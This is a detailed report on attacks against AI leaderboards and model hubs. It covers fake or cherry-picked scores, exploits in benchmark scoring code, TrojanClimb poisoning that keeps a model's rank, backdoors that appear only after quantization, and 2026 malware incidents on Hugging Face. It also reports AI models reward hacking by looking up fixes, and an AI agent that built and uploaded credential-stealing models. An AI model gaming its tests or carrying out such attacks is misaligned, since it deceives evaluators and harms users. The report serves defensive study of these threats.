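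| target loss − average loss on the test questions |

Suppose the top three models on a leaderboard have losses of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. An attacker who wants second place would choose a target loss between 0.7 and 0.8, while one who wants first place regardless of suspicion could choose zero. The attacker can easily find the ranked models' losses if the test data is public and the models are downloadable, by running the test on the models near the desired rank.

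The method would be less exact in practice because most leaderboards rank by accuracy or a similar score instead of loss, and new entries keep changing the order. But an attacker would not need an exact rank, since a developer who tries the top five models would try the compromised one whether it placed second or fourth.

Some of the best-known exposures involved very high scores. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that IQuest-Coder-V1's makers claimed 81.4 percent on SWE-bench before an outside report showed that the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' saved history. On Terminal-Bench, the agent OB-1 was in first place when people questioned its time limits. These cases fit the idea that leading scores attract scrutiny, but they are weak evidence that cheating is safer at lower ranks, because nobody knows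 how many inflated lower scores went unnoticed.

Tampering can also lower a score. *Evaluation-Conditioned Trojan Attack* tested ways of making open-weight models do badly on benchmarks. Across 15 models and six benchmarks, brief fine-tuning afterwards restored 64 to 142 percent of the original performance, so someone who tampered with a rival's model could make it look worse than it is.

### Reporting one's own results

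The easiest way to inflate a score is to make one up. This works wherever submitters run the test themselves and the operator accepts the scores they report. It requires no test data or training and leaves no trace in the model. The usual way to expose a made-up score is to rerun the test and get a different result.

According to Terminal-Bench's *Submitting to the Leaderboard*, developers ran the benchmark on their own computers and then contacted its maintainers. Many entries are agents, which are programs that let a model run commands and use tools, so a submitter can cheat through the program as well as the model.

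Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* names several offenders. OB-1's makers changed the time limits in one submission and said they had not known this was cheating. They quickly resubmitted with the correct limits and regained first place, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025). They also stored encrypted solutions inside the agent. The maintainers removed the agent for this, and the company apologized. Another agent, Pilot, had copied the test files into its setup. Its makers called this an accident, and the maintainers invited them to resubmit.

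Terminal-Bench distinguishes cheating from reward hacking, in which the model itself finds a loophole, such as looking up the solution online. It now requires a detailed log of every successful attempt, which an AI judge reads. It gives a zero to any attempt that involved reward hacking and removes any submission that involved cheating. A determined submitter could fake the logs too, but that would take more work than changing one number.

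Public logs also let outsiders look for problems that nobody knew about when the tests were run. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that after the loophole in SWE-bench's saved project histories was discovered, people used the benchmark's published logs to measure how much the loophole had affected the leaderboard.

The AI company Poolside reports in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating, mostly because models could find solutions in project histories or online. Poolside removed the histories, reviewed its runs and found no significant reward hacking. Such checks are good practice, but readers still have to trust the company's account of them.

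### Publishing the best of many attempts

A submitter can gain from luck alone by testing a model repeatedly and publishing only the best result. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of solving each of 89 tasks. Its score in a single run would typically differ from 70 percent by about five points, and the best of ten runs would average between 77 and 78 percent. The gain would be smaller in practice, because real models solve some tasks every time and fail others every time. If the submitter runs the tests privately, nobody else sees the other nine results.

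Repeated submissions can also reveal something about a hidden test, since the submitter learns from each score whether the latest change helped. Researchers were studying this problem by 2015, and *BAITBENCH* mentions an attack that used these scores to climb a public leaderboard.

The best-documented case of selective publishing is on Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* analyzed about two million votes there and found that Meta tested 27 unreleased models in the lead-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on the arena's image leaderboard. Google tested ten. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the arena.

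Cohere also tried the method by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The paper's summary box puts the simulated gain from 10 variants at about 100 points, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. The two figures cannot both be right for the same simulation, since fewer variants should not produce a larger gain.

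LMArena, the arena's operator, disputed all of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the original version of the simulation used an arbitrary amount of random variation and that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. In LMArena's own simulation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of about 11 points. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the advantage shrinks as new votes arrive after release.

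A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, chance typically moves a rating based on 3,000 votes by about six points, and the luckiest of 50 identical copies would on average finish about 14 points too high. Gains of 50 or 100 points would require variants that really differ in how much voters like them, and LMArena considers finding the best variant a legitimate use of the arena. But even 11 points can move a model up several places when only 26 points separate first from tenth, as in the November 2026 ranking. Willison pointed out that LMArena's first public reply didn't address the main objection, that providers could hide the scores of all their other variants.

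The two sides disagree less about who gets the arena's data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of it and Google 19.2 percent, compared with 29.7 percent for 83 open-weight models combined. Adding fully open-source models brings the open share to 38.6 percent, close to the 40.9 percent that LMArena reported. Part of the imbalance comes from the rules for choosing models. LMArena's May 2025 policy gave new models five times the normal weight until they reached 3,000 votes, and gave the top ten models three times the normal weight.

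That policy openly allowed all providers to test multiple variants. If a provider tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena would mark the published score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and release all the votes used in the ranking. The paper had recommended that providers publish the scores of rejected variants, but the policy did not require it.

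An unknown attacker would have found it hard to copy Meta. LMArena said it chose which models to add based on how much interest it saw in them, and it would have had a record of every variant. Selective publishing is easier on a benchmark that submitters run themselves.

### Fooling an automatic judge

Many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers that have no single correct wording. A submitter can train a model to give the kind of answers the judge prefers, or have it add text telling the judge to award a high mark. Research from 2024, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that some added text could mislead AI judges. Anyone who reads the answers may notice such text, but a preferred style is much harder to call cheating.

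*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment that fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data, varying how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. This is a fair objection, but the AI judge makes the experiment more relevant to benchmarks that are scored automatically. The gain came from training on typical prompts, without any text aimed at manipulating the judge.

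### Exploiting flaws in the scoring code

Agent benchmarks need complicated software to set up each task and check the result, and mistakes in that software can give an agent credit for work it did not do. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an AI tool that reads a benchmark's code, looks for flaws and writes a program to exploit them. On nine of the ten popular benchmarks they tested, BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks.

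BenchJack reported 219 flaws, but a few basic mistakes caused most of the damage. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the tests run in the same environment as the submitted code, and the scoring software accepts the results without checking them. Nine lines of code were enough to make every test report success. Flaws that let an answer manipulate an AI judge were among the less serious ones.

BenchJack can now find such exploits with little human help. To benefit from one, an attacker distributing a model would have to train it to use the exploit during the test. This seems possible, since Wang and colleagues limited BenchJack to actions that a model could take in a normal run. However, the exploit would appear in the logs of almost every task and would be easy to find for anyone who checked them.

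Cheating in a model's logs is not proof that anyone intended it. Wang and colleagues cite tests by the evaluator METR in which OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited loopholes in more than 30 percent of runs. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined logs from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix instead of working it out in 63 percent of its successful solutions. The model's scores dropped sharply when Jain's team at the coding company Cursor blocked access to project histories and restricted internet access.

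Weak tests can also accept wrong answers without any exploit. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The top five agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points, the leader dropped to fifth, and all of the top 30 changed rank.

Correcting a benchmark does not always change its ranking. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking of 19 agents almost unchanged. The direction of the errors may explain the difference. The Terminal-Bench fixes raised scores, so the old version had mostly been rejecting correct solutions. *SWE-ABS* removed credit for incorrect solutions, and of the two errors, only crediting incorrect solutions helps someone inflate a score.

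Repairs work best on benchmarks with a sound basic design. After an AI agent made one round of fixes, almost all of BenchJack's original exploits failed, but BenchJack found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of fixes brought the share below 10 percent on those four, and to zero on two. Wang and colleagues concluded that some of the others need a redesign because the agent being tested and the scoring software aren't separated enough.

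Leaderboard operators have also replaced benchmarks, with mixed results. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Most of the problems made tasks unfairly hard, but human reviewers thought the main fault in 9.4 percent of tasks was that incomplete fixes could pass.

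The evaluation company Artificial Analysis has since replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its rankings, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Epoch AI, a research group, describes DeepSWE as a set of 113 original tasks that agents attempt without internet access. Models may already be tuned to it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared results on 89 of the tasks with those on versions that had slightly different requirements or starting code. On the altered versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. The altered tasks may be somewhat harder, so familiarity with the originals may not explain the whole drop.

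## Testing whether a poisoned model can keep a high rank

An inflated score is useful to an attacker only if the model is still harmful. In 2025, Suri and colleagues tested whether a model could rank high and remain harmful, using a training method they call TrojanClimb. They poisoned four kinds of model and calculated where each would place on a leaderboard. The models showed the harmful behavior in 83 to 99 percent of tests. Their changes in rank ranged from a fall of five places to a rise of 32, and the large rises occurred only when the team had trained on the leaderboard's own test data.

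Poisoning a model can leave its benchmark score intact because a benchmark covers only a small part of what people use a model for. A science quiz doesn't include summarizing product reviews, so a model that puts phishing links in such summaries can still do well on the quiz. The attacker's main problem is that the model uses the same weights for both tasks, so training it to insert the links can make it worse at the quiz.

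### How TrojanClimb balances four goals

TrojanClimb adds up four losses, one for each thing the attacker wants from the model. Each loss has a multiplier, c, that sets how much it matters, and training then reduces the total:

total loss = c₁ × harm + c₂ × usefulness + c₃ × benchmark + c₄ × recognition

The attacker collects inputs and the answers they want the model to give, and the harm loss measures how far the model's actual answers are from these.

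The usefulness loss keeps the model good at ordinary work. If the attacker has enough examples of ordinary tasks, this loss can be the model's average loss on them. Otherwise, it can be the distance between the model's weights and those of the original, since a model that has barely changed has probably kept most of its abilities. Training briefly or in small steps also limits how far the weights move.

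The benchmark loss is the distance from the target loss described earlier. The recognition loss is for arenas, where attackers need to spot their own model. It compares the model's answers to chosen inputs with other ranked models' answers, and the aim is to make them as different as possible. (The published formula seems to have a sign error, because reducing it would make the answers more alike.)

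An attacker can set a multiplier to zero if the leaderboard makes that goal irrelevant or impossible:

| Leaderboard | Harm | Usefulness | Benchmark | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with public test data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Benchmark with private test data | Yes | Yes, with more weight | No | No |
| Voting arena | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If the test data is private, the attacker's best option is usually to start from a model that already ranks well and change it as little as possible, so that it keeps its rank.

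The experiments followed this formula only loosely. The team trained the text model on a mixture of test questions and poisoned examples, but used no test data to train the speech and image models. None of the reported results shows a model reaching a rank chosen in advance, so that part of the method is still untested.

### What happened in the four experiments

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model did what the attacker wanted. The team did not use any of these inputs in training.

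| Model | Harmful behavior | Attack success before | Attack success after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Favors negative documents about one company | 18.2% | 97.7% | 57 | 26 |
| Embedding | Favors documents containing a chosen web address | 18.5% | 93.5% | 57 | 34 |
| Text | Adds a phishing link to review summaries | 0% | 89.9% | 59 | 27 |
| Text | Gives children's poems an American setting | 0% | 83.0% | 59 | 39 |
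| Speech | Sounds slow and sleepy when a brand name appears | 16.9% | 98.7% | 15 | 20 |
| Image | Adds a sportswear logo to certain pictures | 0.9% | 96.9% | 6 | 4 |

**Embedding models.** Chatbots often use search software built on embedding models to find material for their answers. The team started with bge-large-en-v1.5, which ranked 57th of 208 models for document search on MTEB in May 2025. They created 750 poisoned examples for the first behavior and 2,000 for the second, trained the model on 80 percent of these plus MTEB's public test data, and kept the rest for testing. For the first behavior, they also included searches about other companies with normal results, so that the model would not become biased against every company.

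They then ran searches on 150,000 ordinary documents, to which they had added some that matched the attacker's goal. A search counted as a success only if one of the added documents ranked first. The original model already succeeded about 18 percent of the time. A real attacker would also need such documents to be in the victim's collection. Negative articles about a large company are probably there already, but someone would have to plant documents containing the attacker's web address.

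How far the model rose in rank is uncertain. In the main results, it moved from 57th to 26th for the first behavior, while an appendix describes a jump from 23rd to 3rd after a single pass through the training data. The two results may come from different versions of the ranking, but the paper does not explain the difference.

**Text models.** The team started with Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that ranked 59th on the OpenCompass leaderboard. They trained it for five passes over 100 poisoned examples and 198 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, then ranked it by its GPQA score alone. A model that had memorized all 198 answers should have ranked at or near the top, so this one had probably learned only some of them. The two poisoned versions trained on the same questions but finished 12 places apart. Each question is worth about half a percentage point, so a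 few answers may account for much of that gap.

The team reports no other benchmark scores for the poisoned text models, so it is unclear whether they were still useful for everyday work. A developer who tried one might have noticed a decline and stopped using it.

Poisoned examples made up a third of this training data, but an attack can work with a much smaller share. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes poisoning an AI agent with 100 examples, or 2.5 percent of its training data. The attack succeeded 97 percent of the time. With 80 examples it succeeded about 1 percent of the time, and with 40 it never did. An attacker may need only about a hundred examples, though the minimum probably varies between models and tasks.

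The team poisoned the speech model StyleTTS-2, which ranked 15th on the TTSDS v2 benchmark. They then had it read 200 sentences in ten voices, changing only the brand name in each sentence. The attack counted as a success if the clip naming the targeted brand was longer than all four clips naming other brands. This would happen about 20 percent of the time by chance, close to the 16.9 percent measured before poisoning. The test shows that the poisoned model reliably slowed down for the targeted brand, but not by how much.

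The reference recordings for TTSDS v2 are not public, so the team could not train on them. The fall from 15th to 20th is therefore the best evidence of how much poisoning lowers a model's rank when the attacker cannot inflate the score.

The team found no public benchmark leaderboard for image models, so they built one from 11 well-known models and added a copy of Stable Diffusion XL that they had trained on 300 poisoned images and 200 ordinary ones. The poisoned copy ranked 4th and the original 6th. The gain was one place rather than two, because the original would have ranked 5th without the copy above it.

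That ranking uses CLIP scores, which measure how well a picture matches its prompt. Only 0.012 points separated first place from last, and poisoning raised the score by 0.0015. The team also ranked the models by FID, which measures how closely generated images resemble real ones overall. The original placed 2nd and the poisoned copy 8th. The poisoned copy seems to have followed prompts as well as the original but produced less realistic images.

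### Why owners recognize their own models so easily

The team also built small arenas on their own computers, each with about a dozen models, and checked whether an attacker could pick out the poisoned one. The attacker never mistook another model for it, and missed it in at most 0.2 percent of cases. The team did not simulate any votes, so these results don't show whether the poisoned model could keep a high rank.

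To recognize a model by its answers, outsiders have to train a classifier on samples and hope the model's style is distinctive enough, but an owner can choose a distinguishing mark in advance. Suri and colleagues trained their text model to start certain answers with a short, harmless label, so the attacker only had to look for that label. After one pass through the training data, recognition was already more than 99.5 percent accurate.

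An embedding model always returns the same results for the same search, so its owner can predict them. The team trained theirs to favor documents that other models ranked just below their top results. This made the model easy to recognize while keeping its results fairly relevant.

For speech and images, the team used the harmful behavior itself as the marker. This saves work but could lose the model votes, since other visitors may also trigger the behavior and few people would prefer a sleepy voice. The image test also assumed that voters write their own prompts. When the arena chooses the prompts, recognizing the model is less reliable, as Naseh and colleagues found in the image arena work described earlier.

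Some of the perfect scores were easy to achieve. The speech detector flagged any clip at least as long as the shortest clip the poisoned model had produced for that sentence, so it was very unlikely to miss the model's clips. Even before poisoning, it missed none of them, but it also wrongly flagged 59 percent of the comparisons that did not include the model. Training reduced these false alarms to 0.9 percent after 19 passes and to zero after 24.

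Even with no false alarms in roughly 900 comparisons, the true rate could be about 0.3 percent. At that rate, about one in six identifications would be wrong in an arena with 129 models, compared with about three in four for the detector discussed earlier, which has a 5 percent false alarm rate. The owner therefore has an advantage even on this cautious estimate.

Owners can also recognize their model's answers without a marker. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, an owner who runs the model behind an API can log every answer it gives and check whether an answer shown in the arena appears in the log. The owner also knows what the model was trained on, which helps in finding prompts where its answers are easiest to recognize.

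However, recognizing the model more accurately does not make it appear more often. In the earlier simulation, a perfect detector needed only about a fifth fewer interactions than one that was 90 percent accurate.

A hidden marker is not proof of bad intent, because developers also train markers into models for honest reasons, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) explains. They teach a model to give a distinctive output to particular inputs so they can later check whether someone else's service is running a copy of it. They design these markers to survive fine-tuning and quantization.

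### Would this work on a live leaderboard?

Suri and colleagues did not submit any of their models, because they did not want to put harmful models on public rankings. They calculated the scores themselves and looked up where the models would have ranked, so their results cannot show whether a maintainer would have noticed something odd and rejected a submission. They also told the leaderboards' maintainers what they had found.

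In the main results, the highest-placed poisoned model on a real leaderboard was a speech model that fell from 15th to 20th. Someone who tried only the top five models would not have come across any of the poisoned ones, unless the appendix's unexplained 3rd place for an embedding model is right. A real attacker would probably start with a stronger model, but nobody has tested whether a model in the top five would stay there after poisoning. Losing five places, as the speech model did, would push any of them out.

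The team also did not report results for models trained on the test data without the poison, so the experiments don't show how much the poison itself lowered the models' rank. The embedding and text results show that training on the test data can more than make up for any damage from poisoning, but they are weak evidence that the damage is small.

Three of the four starting models came out in 2023 and the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, in 2024, so all four would rank much lower today. The exact ranks are out of date, but an attacker could apply the same method to a newer model. There is no obvious reason why newer models would resist it, and later work has poisoned models from 2026 by a related method. No one seems to have independently replicated TrojanClimb itself.

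The argument also assumes that a higher rank brings more downloads, an effect Suri and colleagues did not measure. Later research has not settled the question. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 31 features to compare popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. Popular models had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers. Given one model from each group, a program using such features could pick the more downloaded one about 86 percent of the time.

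Leaderboard rank was not one of the 31 features, so the study does not show how much it matters. Wu and colleagues also left out models less than six months old. Interest in a new model usually fades within weeks, so their results may reveal little about the period that matters most to an attacker. If good documentation attracts downloads, though, an attacker can write it with little effort.

Some evidence suggests that people choose models in other ways. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about how they choose language models, and seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers. One had never checked a ranking. All eight preferred arenas to benchmark leaderboards. The sample is very small, and the peers who recommend a model may have found it on a leaderboard.

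Popular models do not always perform well. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) describes a sentiment-analysis model that was 12th by downloads but 266th by performance on one test. The model's name suggests it is for German text, so the test may not have been fair. Still, if many people download models without checking their performance, a better rank would influence fewer of them than Suri and colleagues assume.

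### When the tested files differ from the downloaded files

An attacker can avoid having a poisoned model evaluated by submitting a clean one, waiting for the score, and then replacing the files. The owner of a Hugging Face repository can upload new weights at any time, and the score applies only to the files that were tested. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns about this kind of swap inside AI companies, where an intruder would need access to the legitimate weights. On a model hub, the attacker already owns the repository and doesn't need to break in.

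A swap is easier than TrojanClimb because the attacker doesn't have to balance harm against performance during the test. But it leaves clearer evidence, since anyone who kept the original files can see that the new ones differ.

Derivative models create a similar gap without a swap, because the leaderboard never tested them. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker distributes only an adapter. The original model keeps its legitimate score and its files are unchanged, but it becomes harmful once a user attaches the adapter.

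### Harm that appears only after quantization

Quantization can create a third kind of gap, in which the leaderboard and the user start from identical files but get different behavior because the user's software quantizes the model when loading it. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that an attacker could use this against language models.

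The attack relies on rounding. Suppose quantization rounds every weight to the nearest tenth. Weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so two models with different weights can become the same quantized model. The attacker first trains a harmful model and works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. They then train the harmful behavior away while keeping every weight within its range. The published model behaves well, but quantizing it restores the harmful behavior.

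This made little difference to benchmark scores in two experiments on models that write code. The first, from the 2024 work, uses 8-bit quantization. The second, from *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025), uses a 4-bit version of GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. "Secure code" is the share of the model's answers in which an automatic checker found no security flaws. HumanEval is a programming benchmark, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

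| Model and test | Original | Altered, full precision | Altered, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 3B: secure code | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| StarCoder 3B: HumanEval | 20.2% | 23.6% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: secure code | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: HumanEval | 37.9% | 39.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU | 65.9% | 65.7% | 64.6% |

At full precision, both altered models wrote safer code than the originals and scored slightly higher on HumanEval. Testing only these versions would have given no reason to rank them lower, and a leaderboard based on security would have ranked them higher. The quantized versions did almost as well on the ordinary benchmarks, so testing them would have revealed the problem only if someone checked their code for security flaws.

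GGUF models are often quantized by volunteers, who convert promising new models into several smaller formats and upload them for others. If an attacker has trained a model to become harmful when quantized, a trustworthy volunteer may unknowingly distribute a harmful version. The attacker does not know which format a user will choose, so Egashira and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to become harmful in any of nine formats. It wrote secure code 100 percent of the time at full precision and between 11 and 44 percent of the time after quantization, depending on the format.

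Other behaviors were less reliable. When the attack targeted a single format, a model trained to refuse reasonable requests did so in 22 to 29 percent of cases after quantization. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates, 86 percent for refusals and 92 percent for inserted advertisements. Its attacks targeted simpler quantization methods than GGUF, so better training explains only part of the difference.

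The attack also works on recent models that use software tools. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) altered models from the Qwen3.5 family to make a harmful tool call if the model had been quantized and the input contained a trigger. Earlier methods had damaged the models' ability to call tools, which would have made the attack useless. In tests with the best-performing quantization method, the attack succeeded 76 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and task. At full precision, the trigger never had any effect.

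In one demonstration, Liu and Yan ran identical files of a nine-billion-parameter model on two servers, one at full precision and one at four bits. The model behaved normally at full precision but made the harmful call in every test at four bits. Comparing files would confirm that a user has the model the leaderboard tested, but not that it will behave the same way on the user's machine.

Other experiments suggest the attack is less reliable when the attacker guesses wrong about the user's software. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, trained translation models to swap "friend" and "enemy" in military messages once the models were quantized to 8 bits. One model swapped 86 percent of the relevant terms at 8 bits but only about 5 to 6 percent at 4 bits. Another model's rate fell from 84 percent at 8 bits to 46 percent with one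 4-bit method and to 5 percent with two others. All the messages were synthetic, and real ones may be harder to corrupt so consistently.

Dardini and colleagues also found a performance loss at full precision that barely appears in the code experiments. Their translation models lost 5 to 6 points on BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference. Two small language models lost 4 to 7 percentage points on a set of MMLU subjects. Losses that large could move a model down many places on a crowded leaderboard. Whether a model keeps its rank therefore seems to depend a lot on the model and the task.

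A simpler attack than this one could get a poisoned model past an ordinary benchmark leaderboard, because the test questions are unlikely to trigger a well-chosen backdoor. Hiding the harm until quantization mainly helps against people who examine the full-precision model more closely, perhaps because they noticed its rank. In an arena, the attacker would still need a separate marker to identify the model, because the hidden behavior would not appear if the operator ran the model at full precision.

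Adding small random changes to the weights before quantizing can remove the hidden behavior by pushing some weights out of the ranges the attacker relied on. This restored normal code security in the GGUF experiments, but the right amount of noise varied by model. A level that worked well for a Qwen model was ten times what Llama 3.1 8B needed, and it began to make Llama worse at other tasks.

A newer method, *ReQOR* (2026), repairs the quantized model by comparing how it and the full-precision version process harmless inputs. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes another way to remove such backdoors. *ReQOR* and adding noise before quantizing both require the full-precision model, so someone who downloaded only a volunteer's quantized copy would have to get the original weights first to use either.

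## Checking which compromised models have reached users

Laboratory experiments cannot show whether attackers use leaderboards in practice. Security researchers have found many compromised models on Hugging Face, some with thousands of downloads. But none of the main incident reports from 2026 describes a model that gained users through a voting arena or a benchmark leaderboard. The closest case is a fake OpenAI model that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026, almost certainly with the help of fake accounts.

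The attackers also used different methods from those in the experiments. Every attacker relied on malicious files, and no report mentions harmful behavior trained into a model's weights.

| Reported in 2026 | What the model appeared to be | What the attacker wanted | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | A Qwen2 language model | Remote control of the computer | 108 |
| May | OpenAI's Privacy Filter | Passwords and cryptocurrency wallets | About 244,000 |
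| October | Small Qwen2 test models | Computing power to mine cryptocurrency | Over 32,000 |
| November | A Llama model and a Mistral model | Passwords and keys from servers | Not reported |
| November | "Uncensored" models | To get users or AI agents to run a command | 2,428 |

### A fake model at the top of the trending list

On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the attacker had copied the description of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction on the fake page to download the repository and run a script.

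The script first ran harmless code that looked like an ordinary model loader. On Windows, it then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it without opening a window. The attacker could change this command without touching the repository, so the repository's files did not show what the script would install. HiddenLayer found that the script installed a program that took screenshots and collected saved passwords, browser sessions, Discord logins and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the script failed without showing an error.

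The repository reached first place on the trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The popular quantized copy of Phi-3.5-mini mentioned earlier had 304,000 downloads in a month. HiddenLayer considered the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated" and examined the accounts behind the likes. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names that combined a first name, a last name and digits, 153 had names that combined an adjective, a noun and digits, and only ten fit neither pattern.

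These names are strong evidence that most of the likes were fake. The evidence on downloads is less direct because HiddenLayer did not break them down by source, but a simple program could have produced most of the 244,000 downloads. The published figures also don't show how many real users came from the trending list and how many were searching for OpenAI's model by name.

Some of the suspicious accounts followed another user, anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories containing nearly the same malicious script on April 24. The repositories' names referred to well-known models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6. HiddenLayer reported the fake Privacy Filter to Hugging Face, which removed it.

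This case supports part of Suri and colleagues' argument, since the attacker evidently thought a high place on a public list was worth faking. It is weaker evidence about leaderboards, because a trending list reflects recent attention, so the attacker did not have to do well on a test or win votes against other models.

### Fake models that run code when loaded

The campaign with the most repositories began in September 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in a Russian-language news article, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, that Pluto Security, another security company, found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The attacker presented the models as small versions of Qwen2 for testing, hoping to reach people who run AI models on servers with graphics cards, which are also useful for mining cryptocurrency.

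Some models on Hugging Face come with their own Python code. The usual loading software runs this code only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. Anyone who did so with one of the compromised models started the malware before any weights loaded. The most popular malicious repository contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a system process and removed competing miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server.

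That repository had 28,412 downloads by October 28, most of the campaign's total. Many of these may have been automated, but this case offers better evidence of real infections than the others. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl. It also saw nine machines, probably from a single cluster, start mining at the same moment. They stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

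Pluto discovered the first wave of repositories because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face had blocked the most popular model by the time Antipov wrote about it on October 31, though a copy was still available from another account. Hugging Face's automatic scanners had missed the threat because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not recognize harmful behavior in the Python code.

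Someone had used the same disguise in March. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository with no real weights, only a small file that connected the victim's computer to a server the attacker controlled. The repository had been on the hub for three days. Some of Hugging Face's scanners had reported no issue, and the rest had not yet checked it.

The harmful file in that case was a pickle, a Python data file that can run code when someone opens it. Attackers were using pickles before 2026. Rapid7, a security company, found that attackers had distributed remote-control software through pickle-based model files on Hugging Face. It also mentions malicious pickles that installed Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, two security-testing tools that criminals often misuse.

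In November 2026, an AI agent attempted a similar attack and exposed its own credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes a report by the security company JFrog about an account that published a supposedly fine-tuned Llama model on November 24. The repository contained code that copied passwords and keys from any server that loaded the model, then uploaded them to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after publication, this code ran on the machine that had created it and exposed the agent's API key, database password and task list.

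JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing it. The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to learn how loading software would handle them. Five hours after the first model, it published a second, which had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it.

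Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims. The attack failed, but it suggests that an agent can do much of the work of producing fake models. That would make removing repositories less effective, since an attacker could replace a deleted one within hours at little cost.

### Models that changed after upload

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the broadest of these searches, a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, conducted for the security project Malspark on November 26, 2026. The scan found five malicious models, all in the GGUF format, from two accounts.

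Both attackers used chat templates. A chat template is a small program, supplied with the model, that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. It can add instructions that never appear in the chat window, so a model can misbehave without being trained to.

The account with the most downloads, Mir2k, created 14 repositories on November 22. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that 12 were empty and named after models people expected to come out soon. The attacker presumably wanted these repositories to be among the first search results on the day of a release. The other two repositories held "uncensored" models, meaning ones with their safeguards removed.

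Both model files also contained a hidden Windows program in a part that the usual software never reads. The models ran normally, and for the first few days their templates were harmless. On November 26, the attacker replaced both templates with ones that instructed the models to begin every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it would unpack and start the hidden program. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam, and it mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

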